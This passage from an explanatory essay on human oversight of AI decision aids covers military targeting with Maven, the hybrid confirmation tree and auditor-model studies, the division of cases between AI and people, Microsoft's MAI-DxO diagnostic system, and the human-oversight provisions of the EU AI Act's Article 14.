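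Without the report, outsiders can't tell who saw the age warnings, how long anyone spent on the Minab file, or what Maven displayed beside it. Those details would help show whether the operators ignored a clear sign or approved a file that looked like hundreds of others.

### Early AI-assisted strikes in Somalia

Evidence from more than one strike is scarce. In November 2026, Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of earlier American operations. It reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven's algorithms there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the algorithms reduced harm.

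The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so Shabibi could not compare strikes with and without it. A comparison of the periods before and after its introduction can also reflect changes in the number of strikes, their locations or the rules for approving them. The finding is a reason to doubt that AI made strikes safer, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the increase.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If his account is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle but could not supply the key fact of who was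 inside.

In these early operations, Maven's algorithms identified objects in images and video, often as events unfolded. At Minab, the planners had days and a fixed target, so the Somali figures are little help in estimating how often an outdated record leads to a strike on the wrong place.

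## Procedures that do not leave the weighing to one person

At Minab, extra reviewers would have added little if they had all read the same wrong database entry. In most of the other cases, one operator had to weigh the advice against everything else they knew, and people often do this badly. The fixed-priority rule for collision warnings avoids the problem by taking away the pilot's choice. Newer procedures still involve people in the decision but rely less on how well they weigh advice. These procedures differ in whether a fact that only the operator knows can still affect the outcome.

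### Two separate answers and a tie-break

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI system judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 moles correctly, the AI diagnoses 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A second doctor, also right 75% of the time, settles their disagreements.

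| First doctor and AI | Moles | Second doctor needed | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 60 | No | 60 |
| Both wrong | 5 | No | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Yes | 15 |
| Only the doctor right | 15 | Yes | 11 |

The second doctor sees 35 moles, and the procedure gets about 86 right in total. If the first doctor and the AI shared ten mistakes instead of five, they would disagree on only 25 moles and need the second doctor less often, but five more mistakes would go through unchecked.

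Berger and colleagues tried the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI and worked out what each pair would have decided. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The difference was about 4.5 points when they pooled the data. The procedure also clearly beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews. People working alone spotted these only 51% of the time, so they made poor tie-breakers.

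The second person had to step in for between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and about a third on average. What happened in those cases explains the gain:

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Right after one person sees the advice | Right after a tie-break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

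In 100 cases with 34 disagreements, people who see the advice get about 17.5 of the 34 right, and the tie-break gets 21 right. Each extra correct decision therefore takes roughly ten second opinions, or about eight using the pooled estimate.

In the second row, where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the tie-break kept the right answer less than half the time. An operator who knows a decisive fact that the AI lacks will often be in this position. For example, a driver who can see the flood could lose the vote to an office colleague who has the same map as the app. The datasets can't show how often this would happen, because people had mostly judged the same images or texts as the AI.

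The risk is smaller if the second person can find the same fact. In the Hamburg experiment, most pilots who worked without AI avoided Hanover, so a second pilot who had not looked at the app would probably have broken the tie correctly. The first person could also tell the second what they know. That would make the second person's judgment less independent, but a fact that is easy to check, such as water on the road, is worth passing on. Berger and colleagues did not test this.

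Berger and colleagues did not run the procedure live either, so its added time can only be calculated. If each judgment takes a minute and a colleague is free at once, the average decision takes 80 seconds instead of 60, but each disputed case takes a full extra minute. They suggest saving the best people for tie-breaks. With a tie-breaker from the most accurate third, people in the least accurate third did 17 points better than they did with advice. At night, however, that colleague may be asleep or in surgery.

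### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

When no second person is available, a second model, called an *auditor model*, can screen the first model's predictions. It learns when the first model tends to be wrong or unsure. If it flags a prediction as likely to be bad, the system withholds that prediction from the operator.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the records of emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. The AI predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and at discharge which would return within 30 days.

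The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how they would have responded to the AI, so no clinicians took part. Simulated clinicians always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and they accepted 20% of warnings about other patients. They never followed a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

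The scores below measure how well each arrangement separated patients who had the outcome from those who didn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The ranges cover three versions of the auditor.

| | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
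| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians at triage, and hiding predictions lost at least half of the benefit. At discharge, where the clinicians were more accurate, showing them every prediction lowered their accuracy to about the AI's level. Hiding the doubtful predictions prevented most or all of that damage, but in Boston the clinicians would have done even better with no AI. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the AI or its clinicians are more accurate before it installs an auditor, and that is hard to establish from records. Fast treatment may have kept a patient whom staff rightly ranked as urgent out of intensive care, and the scoring then counts the ranking as a mistake.

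The results also depend on how the simulated clinicians behave. Changing the 20% figure made little difference, but Brown and colleagues did not test removing the rule that clinicians always defer on elderly or complicated patients. Under that rule, a doctor who has just examined an old man and found him well still accepts the warning. The simulation therefore ignores doctors' private information about the patients for whom a bedside examination may matter most.

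In real use, an operator who sees no advice decides on what they know, so the advice can't reduce the weight they give to private information. It is hard to know when to hide the advice. An auditor can learn that predictions about a certain type of patient are often wrong, but it can't learn from the records that this patient's daughter has just mentioned an empty pill bottle. One of the three versions did use the clinician's own assessment as an input. Private information could then have an indirect effect, because the clinician's disagreement could help cause the advice to be hidden, but the clinician has to record an assessment first.

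Hiding a prediction takes none of the operator's time, but a doctor may read the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is safe, much as some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Brown and colleagues worry that clinicians who learn that the system hides its bad predictions may trust the visible ones too much. That trust would become dangerous if the patient population changed and nobody updated the auditor.

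### Choosing when to automate, assist or stay silent

A designer can also let the AI decide some cases alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a way to choose among the three options using only how often people are right at each level of AI confidence.

Researchers asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. They also saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, statements rated 90% likely to be true were true 90% of the time.

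Anyone who followed a 90% rating would be right 90% of the time. People who saw such confident ratings did worse, because they sometimes overruled them wrongly. When the rating was 50%, following it was no better than a coin toss, but people got 62% right. People were more accurate than the ratings between about 33% and 69%. The best policy was to let the AI decide outside that range and to give people the statements inside it, along with the AI's rating.

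A second experiment, with about 2,000 new participants, compared this policy with four others. The times are averages over all statements and count the automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People always see the AI's rating | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People always see one of three broad ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
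| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its rating | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its rating | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have got 73.3% right, so people improved accuracy, but nearly all of the gain came from dividing up the statements. Showing people the rating on the uncertain statements added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The radiology experiment suggested the same.

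Confident ratings also made people work less, and they spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this loss of effort did only modest harm to accuracy. People's overconfidence in their own judgment did more harm, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The participants gave about the right weight to the AI's rating but too much to their own information, whereas the radiologists had mainly given the AI too little.

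On average, it is sensible for an operator in a hurry to spend less time checking confident advice, but this is risky when the system is confident only because it lacks a fact. The driver's app recommends the river road with the same confidence on a wet night as on a dry one, so a driver who checks confident advice less carefully is less likely to look up and notice the water.

Full automation removes even that chance, because nobody looks at the case. In the fact-checking task, this barely reduced accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a formula with access to both the person's answer and the AI's rating for every statement would have been right 75.3% of the time, against 74.9% for their best policy. But anybody could look up these statements. The calculation is poor evidence about rare, decisive facts that only one person can see, because such facts barely change an average.

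The method also needs ratings that are accurate in the conditions where people use them. A designer can readjust the ratings as conditions slowly change, but not in the middle of an emergency.

### Systems that ask for what they lack

None of these procedures gives the system the missing fact, but a system that asks questions can get it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that starts from a patient's first complaint and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. Several AI agents discuss the possible diagnoses and the next step, taking the cost of tests into account.

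| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist doctors correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The tests that Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator chose would have cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' choices, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The doctors worked alone with reference materials. Hospitals usually give cases like those in the study to specialists or teams, and the study did not include either.

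Much of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right, at an estimated $8,400 per case. The panel of agents added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case. In the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. It helped a weaker model far more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69% on the journal cases. GPT-5 alone presumably ordered tests too, since its cases had a cost. If so, these comparisons measure the benefit of asking in a more organised way, not of asking at all.

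A deadline limits this remedy because answers take time. Laboratories can't return test results at once as a simulation can, and MAI-DxO weighed tests by their price, whereas an emergency team would have to weigh them by the delay they cause. Suppose a system is 70% sure of a treatment, and the wrong treatment would lower the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Treating at once then carries an expected loss of 6 points (30% of 20). A scan would identify the right treatment in 40 minutes, but if every ten minutes of delay lowers the chance of survival by 2 points, waiting would lower it by 8, so the team should treat without the scan. Asking the patient's husband takes one minute, which lowers the chance by 0.2 points. Even if his answer removes only half of the expected loss, it saves 3 points, so the system should ask.

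When time is short, slow tests become impractical before quick questions do, and the quickest questions are often those the operator can answer. Private information is the easiest missing context to collect because someone present already has it. Even so, a team leader who is answering questions on a screen is not watching the child, and a pilot with 25 seconds before a possible collision has no time to answer anything.

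The system also has to ask the right question. Questions about the diversion app's existing criteria would not have brought up the queue for Hanover. A system built on a language model, like MAI-DxO, could ask whether the crew knows of anything that isn't in the table, and use an answer its designers never foresaw. No one has tested whether a busy crew would think of the traffic when asked. Microsoft plans to assess MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will talk to it alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

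### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and protects the operator's power to refuse. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for sorting emergency calls. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable the people who oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
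- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The power to override legally allows an operator to act on information the system lacks, but it doesn't help the operator recognise which facts are missing. The duty to explain a system's limitations might help if providers met it by disclosing which inputs the system uses, but Article 14 does not specifically require a list of inputs. It also sets no minimum time for an overseer to think, so an operator could have all the powers the article lists but only seconds to use them.

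Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working context cause the bias. A provider can write a warning about overreliance, but the hospital or dispatch centre decides how many cases each person handles.

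Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Unlike the tie-break, this rule requires both people to agree, so one person who knows that the suspect was elsewhere can block the action. The second check adds less if the same resemblance misleads both people.

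These requirements do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring regulators to take its requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components, so they can keep a fixed-priority rule where a pilot's discretion would do more harm than good.
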